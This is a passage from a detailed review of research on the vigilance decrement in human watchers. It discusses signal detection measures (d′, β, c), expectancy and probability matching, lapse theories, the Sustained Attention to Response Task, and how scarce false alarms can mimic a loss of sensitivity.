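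Broadbent and Gregory still had to explain why Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found a clear fall in sensitivity (d′) with the continuous clock. They tentatively suggested that sensitivity drops in tasks that require difficult sensory adjustments, while in other tasks people merely become reluctant to report doubtful signals. *The vigilance decrement* calls this highly unlikely, because d′ fell on the clock whether the pauses were easy or hard to detect, and Broadbent and Gregory's flashes were moderately difficult to detect. This dismissal may be hasty, because d′ measures how well people discriminate, not what their eyes have to do, and following a hand that never stops could be tiring even when its pauses are easy to see. By 1971, Broadbent had accepted that d′ falls when events come fast, but he kept the criterion explanation for brief signals at slow rates.

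In *Signal Probability and Vigilance* (1969), Alan Baddeley and Colquhoun then varied how common the signals were across five groups, each tested for 40 minutes. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. Signals made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, depending on the group, so the group with the fewest saw about 24 over the session and the group with the most saw more than 400.

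The groups with more signals detected a larger share of them and also made more false alarms, as expected if common signals make people readier to say yes. In the analysis, the effect was on the criterion and not on d′. As the session went on, hits and false alarms both tended to fall. The criterion became somewhat stricter, more so at the lower signal probabilities, and d′ stayed level.

This is good evidence that caution alone can produce a decline, but not that it usually does. Comparing disks side by side is a simultaneous task, for which Parasuraman's taxonomy also predicts no loss of sensitivity.

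By the 1970s, many other experiments had given the same result. Reece (1973) reported in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* that d′ stayed constant and β rose in most studies that had found a decrement and applied signal detection theory to it. At the 1976 conference in Italy, Swets reviewed about 30 more applications of the theory, roughly half of them in industry, and his chapter appeared the following year. He wrote, "The consistent result of passing time is a progressively stricter decision criterion." He judged that the stricter criterion often accounted for all of the lost detections and almost always for some, and he thought significant losses of d′ were unlikely in typical tasks.

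See and colleagues' meta-analysis later undermined this verdict's claim that sensitivity losses are rare, but it did not challenge the claim about the criterion. That second claim has held up even in experiments, such as Skinner and colleagues', where d′ also fell.

### Learning how rare signals are

Signal detection theory describes a change of criterion without explaining it. James Deese suggested a reason in 1955, before anyone applied the theory to vigilance. His expectancy theory holds that a watcher keeps a running average of how often signals have come and uses it to judge how likely the next one is. The average is usually too high at the start because, as Teichner complained, people tend to practise with far more signals than they meet in the test. As the watch goes on, the estimate falls, and the watcher becomes more likely to take a doubtful jump of the pointer for an ordinary one.

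In the late 1970s, A. Craig made the idea more precise with probability matching, the finding that trained and informed observers tend to report signals about as often as signals occur. Craig measured this by the ratio of reports, right or wrong, to signals. If watchers begin by expecting too many signals, the ratio starts above 1 and should fall towards 1.

Matching the number of reports to the number of signals can greatly reduce detections. Suppose that one item in twenty is a signal and that a watcher starts with 80% hits and 5% false alarms. In 1,000 items, the watcher makes about 88 reports, 40 of them correct, for 50 signals, a ratio of 1.75 reports per signal. To bring that ratio down to 1 with d′ unchanged at 2.49, the watcher has to become strict enough that hits fall 15 points to 65% and false alarms fall to 1.8%. Matching would also explain why detections level off after the early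 drop, since a watcher whose reports already match the signals in number has no reason to become stricter.

Craig and Colquhoun first used this account in 1977 to explain a decline within sessions in an inspection task. A year later, Craig applied it to the results of 30 published studies. People did tend to report too often at first, and the later fall in the ratio accounted for much of the rise in β.

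A falling ratio does not prove matching, because people also make fewer reports when they stop attending for part of the time, or when they keep the same cutoff while the signals become harder to see. Matching differs from those explanations in where the ratio should stop falling. It also implies that watchers who report too seldom at first should become readier to report as the watch goes on, a change not expected from tiredness or inattention.

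Experimenters can test expectancy more directly by changing the signal rate during the watch. Reece did this in a listening task with only four people per group. When signals became more common over the session, people's criteria relaxed and the decline was smaller than in control groups. In a second experiment, with a visual task, Reece kept the rate of real signals constant and inserted a growing proportion of artificial ones, and the decline disappeared. Deese would have expected both results. But more signals also make a watch less dull, so they might have worked by holding people's attention.

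The same people took part in the listening experiment on five days. Detections declined within the session on the first three days but held steady on the fourth and fifth. This fits the idea that the decline comes from expecting too many signals, since it should then disappear once people know the rate. But a whole session of hearing how rare signals are should give people a better estimate for the next day, so this explanation has to assume that they learned slowly for the decline to continue on the second and third days.

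Some of Norman Mackworth's results are harder to explain by expectancy. Half an hour's rest fully restored detections, although it gave the men no reason to think that double jumps had become more common. The danger-zone briefing did not help, even though, according to Shalev, it led men to expect more signals. These results count more against expectancy as the whole explanation than against a change of criterion, because a man could also become more willing to report when he was rested or when somebody had just telephoned to ask for a special effort.

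### The best cutoff

Whether growing caution is a mistake depends on how common signals are and how much harm each kind of error does. A watcher has to deal with both the consequences of errors and uncertainty about what they perceive. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) point out that research on perception tends to neglect the consequences, and economic research tends to neglect the uncertainty.

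Suppose that a proportion p of the items are signals, so that before looking at an item the odds that it is one are p to 1 − p. The evidence from the item is L times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal, which multiplies the odds by L. If the item is a signal, reporting it brings a hit instead of a miss, a gain of V(hit) − V(miss), where V is the value of an outcome and a cost counts as a negative value. If it is not a signal, reporting it brings a false alarm instead of a correct rejection, a loss of V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm). Reporting is worthwhile on average when

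p · L · [V(hit) − V(miss)] > (1 − p) · [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)]

The best cutoff is the point at which the two sides are equal. The value of L at the cutoff is β, so rearranging gives the best β:

β* = [(1 − p)/p] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

If both kinds of error matter equally, the payoffs cancel, so β* is (1 − p)/p and the best cutoff is the one that produces the fewest errors. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same result for the other measure of the criterion, c* = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′.

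A watcher with a d′ of 2.49 might expect 20% of items to be signals because that was the rate during practice. The best β for that rate is 4. In the real watch only 5% are signals, and once the watcher has learned this, the best β is 19. The table shows both settings at the true rate of 5%, with errors per 1,000 items.

| Rate the watcher expects | β* | c* | Hits | False alarms | Missed signals | False reports | Total errors |
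|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.56 | 75% | 3.6% | 12 | 34 | 46 |
| 5% | 19 | 1.18 | 52% | 0.8% | 24 | 7 | 31 |

The hit rate falls by 23 percentage points, more than in most vigilance experiments, but the watcher's overall accuracy improves, with total errors dropping from 4.6% of items to 3.1%.

But misses have nearly doubled, and in most real watches a miss is the more serious error. With these figures, the stricter setting is worse if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the stricter setting raises the total harm per 1,000 items from the equivalent of 157 false alarms to 245. The best β is then 1.9, which gives 84% hits and 6.7% false alarms. A watcher who starts at 75% hits should therefore become more willing to report, even after learning that signals are four times rarer than expected.

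For this reason, Maniscalco and colleagues insist that nobody should call a criterion optimal without naming the goal. Accuracy is an especially poor goal when signals are very rare. With one signal in a thousand items and the same d′, a watcher who minimizes errors reports only about 6% of the signals.

The example also assumes that the watcher learns the true rate, which may be impossible without feedback. People can count only the signals they think they have noticed, so every miss makes signals seem rarer than they are. Suppose the same watcher starts by expecting 20%, always uses the most accurate cutoff for the expected rate, and then takes the share of items just reported as the new estimate. The estimate drops to 7%, then 4%, then 3%, and settles at about 2.2%, less than half the true rate, by which point hits are down to about 39%. Few watchers can be this mechanical, but the example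 suggests another reason why Mackworth's loudspeaker worked, which is that men who heard about each signal they had missed could count those signals too.

If penalties governed the cutoff in practice, an employer could prevent the drift by raising the penalty for misses. Reece describes three attempts to influence watchers in this way, with mixed results. In 1966, Levine had people listen for a faint tone in continuous noise and varied the penalties for misses and false alarms. By the end of the session, β had risen much higher when the penalties were large than when they were small, while d′ was unaffected. The penalties did change people's caution, but not as the formula predicts, because β* depends only on the ratio of the payoffs and should not change when both penalties rise in proportion.

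Williges found in 1971 that signal probability had a significant effect on β but payoffs did not. He suggested that Levine's subjects had relied on the payoffs because nobody had told them how common signals were, whereas his own subjects knew. A year later, Guralnick asked people to judge whether two lines were the same length. One group gained or lost one point for every answer. The other group gained ten points for a hit, lost ten for a miss, and gained or lost one for any other answer, so their optimal β was a tenth of the first group's. The two groups performed almost identically. But the points' only value was towards a $25 bonus for the highest score after eight days, and Reece doubts that this would motivate anyone who was not very competitive.

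These experiments are too few, and gave watchers too little motivation, to show that watchers ignore the consequences of errors. But together with Baddeley and Colquhoun's results, they suggest that watchers' beliefs about how often signals occur affect the criterion more reliably than what an experimenter says about how much a miss matters.

### Is the watcher really biased?

J. D. Balakrishnan objected in 1998 that this case relies too much on β. Researchers calculate β from hits and false alarms, assuming that the two curves keep their shape and only the cutoff moves. If the curves change shape when signals are rare, β can rise even if watchers have not become biased against reporting. He concluded that watchers do not favour either answer, even late in a watch with few signals.

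The argument depends on how bias is defined. *Decision criteria do not shift* (Balakrishnan and MacDonald, 2008) calls a decision rule biased only if the observer gives one answer over some range of evidence that favours the other. A strict watcher should have such a range just below the cutoff, where the evidence is more typical of a signal but the watcher still says no.

Confidence ratings give an indirect view of the evidence behind a watcher's answers. For the cautious watcher with 65% hits, 1.8% false alarms and a β of 8.4, the least confident "no" answers should come from evidence just short of the cutoff. The watcher should therefore give these answers about eight times as often to signals as to non-signals, after allowing for how many there are of each. If the ratio is 1 or less, the watcher does not seem to be rejecting evidence that favours a signal.

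In Balakrishnan's visual discrimination experiments, the ratio was very close to 1 (0.98 in one example), even when one kind of stimulus was nine times as common as the other and people were more than 30 percentage points better at identifying it. People gave the least confident answer on fewer than 2% of trials, so the band of doubtful answers should have been too narrow to make the average misleading. The ROC curves also changed shape with the proportions of the two stimuli, whereas a moving cutoff should only have moved people to different points on the same curve. Balakrishnan preferred models in which people gather evidence bit by bit until they have enough to answer.

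Defenders of the criterion explanation can reply that confidence ratings are noisy. Shane Mueller and Christoph Weidemann proposed that a person's cutoff varies from one trial to the next, and that the boundaries between levels of confidence vary even more. The doubtful "no" answers would then include many cases that were not close calls. In the extreme case, the cautious watcher would rate confidence at random. Signals would then draw a doubtful "no" less often than non-signals only because they draw any "no" less often, and the ratio of the two rates would be 0.35/0.982, or about 0.36. Real ratings presumably fall between perfectly consistent and random, so a ratio near 1 is possible even with a strict cutoff.

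Balakrishnan and MacDonald answered that a ratio near 1 is possible on this account but not necessary. The noise has to be just large enough to bring the ratio to 1 each time, and Mueller and Weidemann gave no reason why it should be. Balakrishnan and MacDonald also found the same pattern when people answered only yes or no and confidence was inferred from the speed of the answer. In their last reply, *Decision noise may mask criterion shifts* (2008), Weidemann and Mueller simulated response times that were random except that they varied slightly more for wrong answers, and the main features of the pattern still appeared. They also pointed to data from another laboratory in which the ratio sometimes jumped well past 1 instead of approaching it smoothly.

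The reply succeeds only in part, because Weidemann and Mueller conclude only that the evidence is not enough to reject a movable criterion, and an explanation that could fit almost any ratio gains little support from fitting the observed one. Balakrishnan's objection does not affect the finding that hits and false alarms often fall together during a watch, which may matter more to an employer than the shape of the curves. But the objection does make it less certain that people are holding back reports they have good reason to make.

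The defence also makes d′ harder to interpret. If a watcher's cutoff varies from moment to moment, some of what looks like poor discrimination is inconsistency in how the watcher answers. If the cutoff became more erratic over an hour, measured d′ would fall even if the signals looked as distinct as they did at the start.

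## The case that watchers stop attending for short periods

A falling d′ and a stricter criterion both describe a watcher who judges every item. Other psychologists think that watchers increasingly fail to judge items at all. A man at the clock may spend a few seconds listening to footsteps in the corridor or planning his evening, and if the pointer makes a double jump in that time, he does nothing. This is a lapse, a period when whether he responds does not depend on what the pointer does. Between lapses he may see double jumps as clearly as he did at the start of the watch and report them just as readily. On this view, detections fall because lapses become more frequent or last longer.

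### Deciding whether to look

Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett suggested in a 1963 review that watchers stop attending for short periods. Other researchers had begun to apply signal detection theory to the watcher's decision about a signal, but Jerison and Pickett were more interested in the earlier decision whether to attend to the display at all. *The vigilance decrement* explains that they borrowed the idea of an "observing response" from experiments in which an animal had to do something before the events of a trial would appear. A person watching a screen has to point their head and eyes at it, converge their eyes and focus. Detections also decline in listening and touch tasks, which don't require these adjustments, so the account has to cover people who face the display while thinking about something else.

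A watcher might stop looking because looking takes effort and rarely finds a signal. In 1964 Jerison and Pickett tested 20 people for 80 minutes, showing some of them 5 items a minute and others 30. The slow group missed about 10% of the signals and the fast group about 70%. Signals made up a smaller share of the items at the fast pace, so each look was less likely to find one, and Jerison and Pickett concluded that people had looked less to save effort. But experiments that kept the share constant also found worse performance at faster rates. The chance of finding a signal cannot explain that result, although the effort of looking more often might.

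In the late 1950s, James Holland counted how often men looked for signals by making them press a key for each brief glimpse of the signals' source. The men pressed more or less often depending on when signals came, in much the same pattern as rats pressing a bar for food, so detecting a signal apparently rewarded them for looking.

Broadbent thought this explained how often people look on average better than why they look less as a watch goes on. A rat slows down when food becomes scarcer. Radar operators and factory inspectors already know how rare signals are, but they still detect fewer signals as each spell of work goes on. If they are deciding whether each look is worth the effort, the effort must grow during the watch, and the theory doesn't explain why it would.

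### Attention that wanders

Broadbent preferred an explanation that did not require a decision. In 1958 he proposed that a filter lets through only part of the information reaching the senses and favours sources that have not been active recently. After a man has watched the pointer for some time, a faint sound, an uncomfortable chair or a daydream is likely to get through instead. "In ordinary terms, attention wanders," he said. He compared these interruptions to blinking because they are short, but he expected them to become more frequent.

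His evidence came partly from people who were working continuously. In 1931 Bills had asked people to name a series of colours, with a new colour appearing after each answer. After a while they occasionally took more than twice their average time to answer, and Bills called these pauses "blocks". Blocks became more frequent with prolonged work, but people's average speed did not necessarily fall, because they could make up the time between blocks.

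Broadbent then took a task that people normally did at their own pace and had a machine set the pace, at the same average rate. Their output of correct responses fell over time. Each block made them miss an item, and they could not make up for it by working faster afterwards. Mackworth's clock also sets the pace, whereas a dangerous reading on Broadbent's twenty dials stayed on display until the watcher's attention returned. This difference would explain why detections fell on the clock but responses to the dials did not become slower, and why Fraser's watchers declined only when each circle appeared briefly.

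Other results fit the lapse account less well. Bakan repeated a missed flash at a higher brightness until the watcher noticed it. A short lapse should therefore have had little effect, but the brightness people needed still rose over the session. Broadbent suggested that the timing of the repetitions might matter. He also admitted that his theory made a firm prediction only for short signals, because the outcome with long ones depends on whether people do better than usual between blocks.

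Mackworth's radar results raise a similar difficulty. Someone who is not attending should miss bright and dim echoes alike, but detections of bright echoes declined only a little. Each echo stayed on the screen for four seconds, so perhaps a bright one could draw a man's attention back, or he could still notice it if his attention returned in time.

There is also evidence that watchers in a poor state sometimes keep responding, but less accurately. In 1958 Jenkins had people respond to occasional flashes of light while they monitored a clock for double jumps. When they responded quickly to the lights, they detected the most double jumps and made the fewest false reports. The higher detection rate suggests that alertness affects both tasks. But they made more false reports when they were slow, whereas someone who had stopped attending and responding should make fewer. Jenkins's subjects must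 have spent at least some of their slow periods judging the clock badly or pressing without judging it.

### The Sustained Attention to Response Task

Interest in lapses revived in the 1990s through work on brain injury. Families often say that an injured relative cannot concentrate, but ordinary monitoring tests had given mixed results with such patients. Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997), in *Oops!*, suspected that these tests required too little active attention, because once a person has learned to press a key for a signal, the signal can trigger the press almost automatically. They therefore reversed the task, so that people pressed for everything except the signal.

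The Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) lasts 4.3 minutes and shows 225 single digits, one every 1.15 seconds. Each digit appears for a quarter of a second, followed by a mask, and its size varies so that people have to read it instead of looking for a familiar shape. They press a key for every digit except 3, which appears 25 times at irregular points, and must give equal weight to speed and accuracy. The mistake of interest is pressing for a 3. Someone who presses in rhythm without reading the digits will make this mistake all 25 times but be right on the other 200 digits.

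As early as 1957, Wilkinson used a reversed vigilance task, in which people pressed for every ordinary item and did nothing when a signal came. According to Broadbent, the decline was the same size as in the normal version. So a reversed task may reveal more lapses in a few minutes without producing a steeper decline over a long watch.

Robertson and colleagues also gave people a questionnaire about everyday slips, such as putting a used match in their pocket and throwing away the box. Among 60 people without brain injuries, SART errors correlated with people's own reports of such slips (0.27) and with reports from people who knew them (0.29). These correlations are weak and account for about 7% and 8% of the differences between people. A conventional test of the same pace and length, in which people pressed for runs such as 5, 6, 7, showed no reliable correlation. With only 60 people, however,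 one test's correlation can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two correlations are similar.

People also sped up before making a mistake. In later experiments reported in *The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999), the four presses before an error took 348 milliseconds on average, compared with 366 when the person correctly held back on a 3. Both papers interpret this as a drift into automatic responding, in which people press because they expect another digit rather than because they have read it.

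Mindlessness theory holds that monotony gives watchers little reason to think about each item, so they withdraw attention and respond by routine. Manly and colleagues describe the mechanism in terms of competing habits. A familiar situation triggers a familiar action unless a supervisory system in the brain intervenes to keep the current goal active. In a dull task, the display does little to remind the person of the goal, so keeping it active depends on that system. Their example of a failure is a Brighton defender in the 1983 FA Cup Final who raised his arms to celebrate when a Manchester United player got past him and scored, then slowly lowered them.

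### Inattention or haste?

Critics doubt that the SART measures attention. Dang, Figueroa and Helton argued in 2018 that it measures a decision to respond quickly. Since eight digits in nine require a press, and participants are told that speed matters as much as accuracy, they can reasonably start pressing early and accept some mistakes. They may be concentrating hard and know at once that they have pressed for a 3, but too late to stop. The faster presses before errors fit this explanation as well as they fit drifting attention. Other participants might be poor at holding back a movement they have begun.

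Manly and colleagues tested whether difficulty in holding back a key press could explain errors on the SART. From 60 volunteers they chose the 15 who reported the most everyday slips and the 15 who reported the fewest. On the SART, the absent-minded group made 8.3 errors out of 25 and the others 4.6. Both groups also did a version in which they had to hold back on half the digits and could rest after every ten. They still had to stop themselves from pressing, but they did not have to keep a rare exception in mind for several minutes. Errors fell to 2.0 and 1.7, and the difference between the groups was no longer reliable.

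If the absent-minded group had been worse at stopping a movement, they should have done worse in the second version too. But both groups made so few errors that a difference would have been hard to detect, as Manly and colleagues acknowledged. The two groups also pressed equally fast on both tasks, which counts against the idea that absent-minded people make more errors just because they choose to go faster.

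The experiment does not rule out haste as a cause of the errors. Everyone pressed more slowly in the version with frequent exceptions, and slowing down would have reduced errors even if attention had stayed the same. The frequent exceptions and the rests also came together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. To show that inattention causes the errors, researchers would need to control people's speed and still find that errors depend on whether their minds are on the task.

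Bedi and colleagues raised a different problem in 2024. As *The vigilance decrement* reports, they linked SART errors to people being too ready to press, and they considered the digits too easy to tell apart for a good test of vigilance. A defender can answer that the digits are easy on purpose, so that an error is unlikely to come from poor eyesight or a faint signal, as it might on a radar screen. But for the same reason, the SART cannot show whether people who watch for faint signals lose sensitivity. A total of errors over four minutes also does not show that lapses become more common with time, which they must do to explain the vigilance decrement. The SART is therefore better evidence that people can act without attending than that such lapses cause the fall in detections.

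### Capacity, control and motivation

Unlike resource depletion theory, mindlessness theory assumes that watchers have plenty of capacity left but are not using it. Its supporters are less clear about why. Robertson and Manly emphasize weak control, meaning a limited ability to keep attention on a task that does not hold it. Critics such as Grier and colleagues (2003) understand mindlessness as a withdrawal of effort, which could also be a loss of motivation. A person who has stopped trying and a person who is trying but keeps drifting would both press in rhythm, so the SART alone cannot distinguish them.

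In 2015 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed resource control theory, which Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) explain in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*. According to the theory, the mind wanders by default, and mind-wandering uses the same attentional resources as watching. The total amount of these resources stays fixed throughout the watch. Executive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist competing thoughts, has to reserve enough of them for the task. That control weakens with time, so a growing share goes to unrelated thoughts, such as dinner plans and worries, and performance suffers.

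The two theories are similar enough that Buckley and colleagues (2016) describe mindlessness and mind-wandering together as one theory of cognitive underload. They differ in that a mindless watcher responds out of routine and need not be thinking about anything in particular, whereas under resource control theory the watcher's resources are being used for something else. *Subjective experience and the attentional lapse*, which used questionnaires and interrupted people during the SART to ask about their thoughts, distinguished absent-minded thoughts about other things from preoccupation with how well one was doing. Someone worrying about their last mistake is still thinking about the test, so a report that their mind was not on the digits does not show that they had disengaged from the test.

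Resource control theory also predicts that executive control weakens during a watch, so people should get worse at other tasks that depend on it. Mindlessness theory does not require this. Early tests went against the prediction. Zholdassova and colleagues found no change in executive control over time, although people often improve with practice on the test they used. Satterfield and colleagues tired out some people's executive control before a vigilance task, and those people's performance declined no differently from other people's.

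Luna and colleagues looked for both declines in one session, using data from 617 people who had worked for 33 minutes without a break. Most trials showed a row of five arrows, and people had to say which way the middle one pointed. The other four sometimes pointed the opposite way, and the researchers measured how well people could ignore them by how much slower and less accurate the responses became. Occasionally the middle arrow sat slightly too high or too low, and people had to report this with a different key.

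In the paper, executive control declined along with vigilance. If the theory is right, people whose control declined most should also have had the largest drop in detections, but the evidence for this was weaker. The correlations were small, and the measure of change in each person's control was very unreliable. An unreliable measure can hide a strong relationship, so the small correlations do not refute the theory. But the simultaneous decline doesn't show that failing control caused the missed signals, because fatigue or boredom could have produced both.

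The cause of these lapses matters to an employer because it affects how much rewards will help. If watchers decide that looking is not worth the effort, as Jerison and Pickett thought, a better reward for looking should help. It should help less if watchers are already trying to attend but their control over their attention has weakened. The effect of Mackworth's telephone call fits either explanation, because the call both encouraged the watcher and interrupted the task.

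### How lapses distort d′ and c

Whatever causes lapses, they create a problem for nearly all the evidence about sensitivity and the criterion. The usual formulas are valid only if every answer comes from comparing evidence with a cutoff. During a lapse the watcher makes no comparison, but the missed signals still lower the hit rate.

Let λ be the share of items that arrive during lapses, and g the guess rate, the chance that an absent watcher reports a signal anyway. If the watcher's rates while attending are H₀ and F₀, the rates that the experimenter observes are

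H = (1 − λ)·H₀ + λ·g

F = (1 − λ)·F₀ + λ·g

An hour into the task, the watcher who started with 80% hits and 5% false alarms might be absent for 18.75% of the items, or about 11 seconds in every minute, and never press the key while absent. Then g is 0, and both rates shrink by the same proportion. Hits fall to 0.8125 × 80% = 65%, and false alarms to 0.8125 × 5%, or about 4.1%. The formulas give d′ = 0.39 + 1.74 = 2.13 and c = −(0.39 − 1.74)/2 = 0.68. The watcher appears somewhat less sensitive and more cautious than at the start, although neither sensitivity nor the criterion has changed during the moments of attention.

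The error comes from how the formulas treat false alarms. A stricter criterion would have cut them to 1.8%, but lapses reduce false alarms by no greater a proportion than they reduce hits. The watcher therefore still makes more than twice as many false alarms as a stricter criterion alone would produce, and the excess shows up in the formulas as poorer discrimination.

Watchers may sometimes press even when they are not attending. If they are inattentive 20% of the time and press on 5% of the items they ignore, hits again fall to 65%, but false alarms stay at 5%. A watcher who attended to every item and kept the same cutoff could produce exactly the same rates if signals became harder to distinguish.

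| What has changed since the start | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d′ | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Stricter criterion | 65% | 1.8% | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Absent for 18.75% of items, always silent | 65% | 4.1% | 2.13 | 0.68 |
| Absent for 20% of items, pressing on 5% of them | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |
| Signals less distinct, cutoff unmoved | 65% | 5% | 2.03 | 0.63 |

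An experimenter who recorded only hits and false alarms for one strength of signal could not separate the last two rows with any amount of data. Even silent lapses would be hard to recognize, because over a thousand ordinary jumps they would reduce false reports only from 50 to about 41, and chance could easily produce a difference that size in one watcher. A fall in d′ is therefore weaker evidence of lost sensitivity than it seems, and a rise in c is weaker evidence of caution.

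Parasuraman's results with lights are harder to explain by lapses, because d′ fell only when people had to remember the usual brightness. Lapses could still be responsible if a watcher whose attention is drifting notices when two lights do not match but misses a slight dimming of both. That is plausible, but anyone who attributes the fall in d′ to lapses has to show that it happens.

Experimenters can use clear signals to tell the explanations apart. A watcher with reduced sensitivity or a somewhat stricter criterion will still report nearly every unmistakable signal, but one who stops attending and doesn't respond for 18.75% of the items will miss about 19% of the signals, however clear they are. Some recent statistical models use this difference to estimate how often people lapse. The signals must not be startling, though, because a flash bright enough to regain a watcher's attention would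 hide the lapse the experimenter is trying to measure.

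## Is the measured loss of sensitivity produced by too few false alarms?

A shortage of false alarms, like lapses of attention, can lower d′ even when signals are as easy to tell from non-signals as before. In 2016 David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that this shortage explains much of the evidence for lost sensitivity. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms. But people in many vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms even at the start, so only their hits can fall noticeably, and the usual formulas then give a lower d′.

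Thomson and colleagues called the evidence of lost sensitivity "extremely weak", but only for "modern" vigilance tasks, a term they did not define. *The vigilance decrement* takes "modern" to mean short, easy tests such as the SART.

Experimenters had known for decades that too few false alarms could distort measures of sensitivity. In their 1970 review, Swets and Kristofferson advised using signals weak enough to keep d′ between 1 and 2, aiming for a false-alarm rate above 2%, and collecting ROC curves where possible. The psychologist Don Norman similarly suggested to Harry Jerison that experimenters should change the task until people made more false alarms. Jerison was reluctant because people on a long watch rarely report things that are not there, and he thought a task altered to make them do so might no longer be a good way to study sustained attention. He also took the rarity of false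 alarms as a hint that signal detection theory might not be the right theory for vigilance.

### A watcher who makes no false alarms

Suppose each block of a watch contains 10 signals and 190 non-signals, and the watcher's true d′ stays at 3.0. The watcher becomes more cautious between the first block and the last, and c rises from 1.0 to 1.4. This moves the cutoff from 2.5 to 2.9 standard deviations above the average non-signal, so the hit rate should fall from 69% to 54%.

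The false-alarm rate should fall from 0.62% to 0.19%, a drop of more than two thirds. But with 190 non-signals per block, a watcher would make an average of 1.2 false alarms in the first block and about 0.35 in the last. About 31% of such watchers would make no false alarms in the first block, 70% would make none in the last, and 21% would make none in either.

The formula for d′ gives no finite value for a watcher with no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to count half a false alarm instead of none. F is then 0.5/190, or 0.26%, and z(F) is −2.79. A watcher with no false alarms in either block gets this value both times. If the hits match the expected rates, d′ is 0.50 + 2.79 = 3.29 in the first block and 0.10 + 2.79 = 2.89 in the last.

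| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69% | 54% |
| True false-alarm rate | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| False-alarm rate after the substitution | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| True d′ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Calculated d′ | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| True c | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Calculated c | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The watcher appears to have lost 0.4 of d′, although only the criterion has changed, and the measured rise in c is half the true rise. With F fixed, any fall in z(H) lowers d′ by the full amount and raises c by half of it, whatever caused the fall. A watcher who kept the same cutoff while true d′ dropped from 3.0 to 2.6 could also make no false alarms in either block, and would then get the same scores. The formulas therefore cannot distinguish a stricter criterion from lost sensitivity in these watchers.

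Most watchers would make at least one false alarm in one of the two blocks. The average calculated d′ for everyone with these true values falls from about 3.0 to 2.8, ignoring chance variation in hits. That is about half the loss in the table, but the group average still falls, so an experiment with enough people would find the drop statistically significant.

The false-alarm rate in this example does fall, but one person gives too few answers to show it. A hundred such watchers together would make about 118 false alarms in the first block and 35 in the last, so the fall would be clear. An experimenter who suspects this problem can therefore check the group's total false alarms before trusting an average of individual d′ scores.

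### Squirrels, lobsters and telephones

Thomson and colleagues tested the argument with a task designed to produce more false alarms. People watched single words on a computer screen and responded only to the names of four-legged animals, such as "squirrel" or "llama". According to *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), which repeated the experiment, each word appeared for a fifth of a second, a new one came every 1.3 seconds, and the five blocks of 100 words took about 12 minutes.

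In each block, one group saw 10 signals (four-legged animals) and 90 ordinary words such as "phone" and "apple". The other group also saw 10 signals, but 10 of its 90 non-signals were lures, creatures without four legs such as a canary or a lobster. More than a hundred people took part online.

For the group with lures, Thomson and colleagues calculated sensitivity and the criterion twice, once using false alarms on all 90 non-signals and once using only those on the 10 lures. In the first block, the false-alarm rate was about 5% for all non-signals and about 33% for the lures alone, so the rate for lures had plenty of room to fall.

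Hits fell during the task, and so did false alarms, including those on lures. People became stricter whether Thomson and colleagues counted all non-signals or only the lures. Sensitivity also seemed to fall when they counted all non-signals, as it did in the group without lures, but not when they counted only the lures. They concluded that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity when experimenters count mostly non-signals that nobody would mistake for a signal.

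However, a shortage of false alarms cannot fully explain the measured loss of sensitivity. In the group with lures, a false-alarm rate of 5% on 90 non-signals is four or five false alarms per person in the first block, which is enough for a later fall to show. The apparent loss is probably also partly due to a separate flaw in A′, the measure of sensitivity.

The experiment also provides little evidence about faint signals. Anyone who can read the word "lobster" knows what it refers to, so a mistake probably reflects a hasty judgement about legs rather than difficulty seeing the word. Gyles and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear what a loss of sensitivity would mean when the signals are easily read digits, and the same is true of words. Finding no loss with words does not show that a radar operator can see a dim echo as well after an hour as at the start.

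In the replication, 130 students did the same task in a laboratory, 67 without lures and 63 with them. They sat in private cubicles, switched off their phones and handed over their watches. Over time, hits and false alarms again fell and the students adopted a stricter criterion, but in the group with lures, hits partly recovered after the third block.

But sensitivity rose on d′ and on A′ with all non-signals included, and on A′ with only the lures included. These results are even less favorable to the idea of lost sensitivity than the original ones, but they do not repeat the main demonstration, in which one scoring shows a loss and the other does not. Claypoole and colleagues rightly describe their support for the original findings as partial.

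False alarms on lures fell steeply, so the students may have improved by learning to check for legs. But a stricter criterion can also raise d′ if the signal curve is wider than the non-signal curve, because the formula assumes equal widths. If the signal curve were 1.25 times as wide, raising the criterion by 0.4 standard deviations would add 0.08 to d′ with no real change in discrimination. This error runs in the opposite direction to the one from scarce false alarms, and could hide a small loss of sensitivity.

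### The defence of lost sensitivity

The same five psychologists, Fraulini and colleagues, had published a reply to Thomson and colleagues the year before. They accepted that very low false-alarm rates expose a limitation of signal detection theory, but denied that this is a good enough reason to abandon lost sensitivity as an explanation for the decrement.

They object that the word task was not a standard vigil, because it lasted only 12 minutes and people did it in uncontrolled surroundings. Most vigilance tasks last between half an hour and several hours. The objection about length is weak, because they themselves cite the experiment in which people's sensitivity to blurred digits fell within five minutes. Their own replication resolved much of the objection about surroundings, since people in quiet cubicles also adopted a stricter criterion and showed no loss of sensitivity on any measure.

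The objection is stronger when it concerns the experiment's use of words. Most of the evidence for lost sensitivity comes from sensory tasks, and Fraulini and colleagues argue that symbolic tasks may affect people differently. This limits what the experiment can show, but it does not answer the argument that too few false alarms can produce a measured loss of sensitivity. The same problem arises in a sensory task when a listener makes no false alarms while trying to pick out a slightly louder tone.

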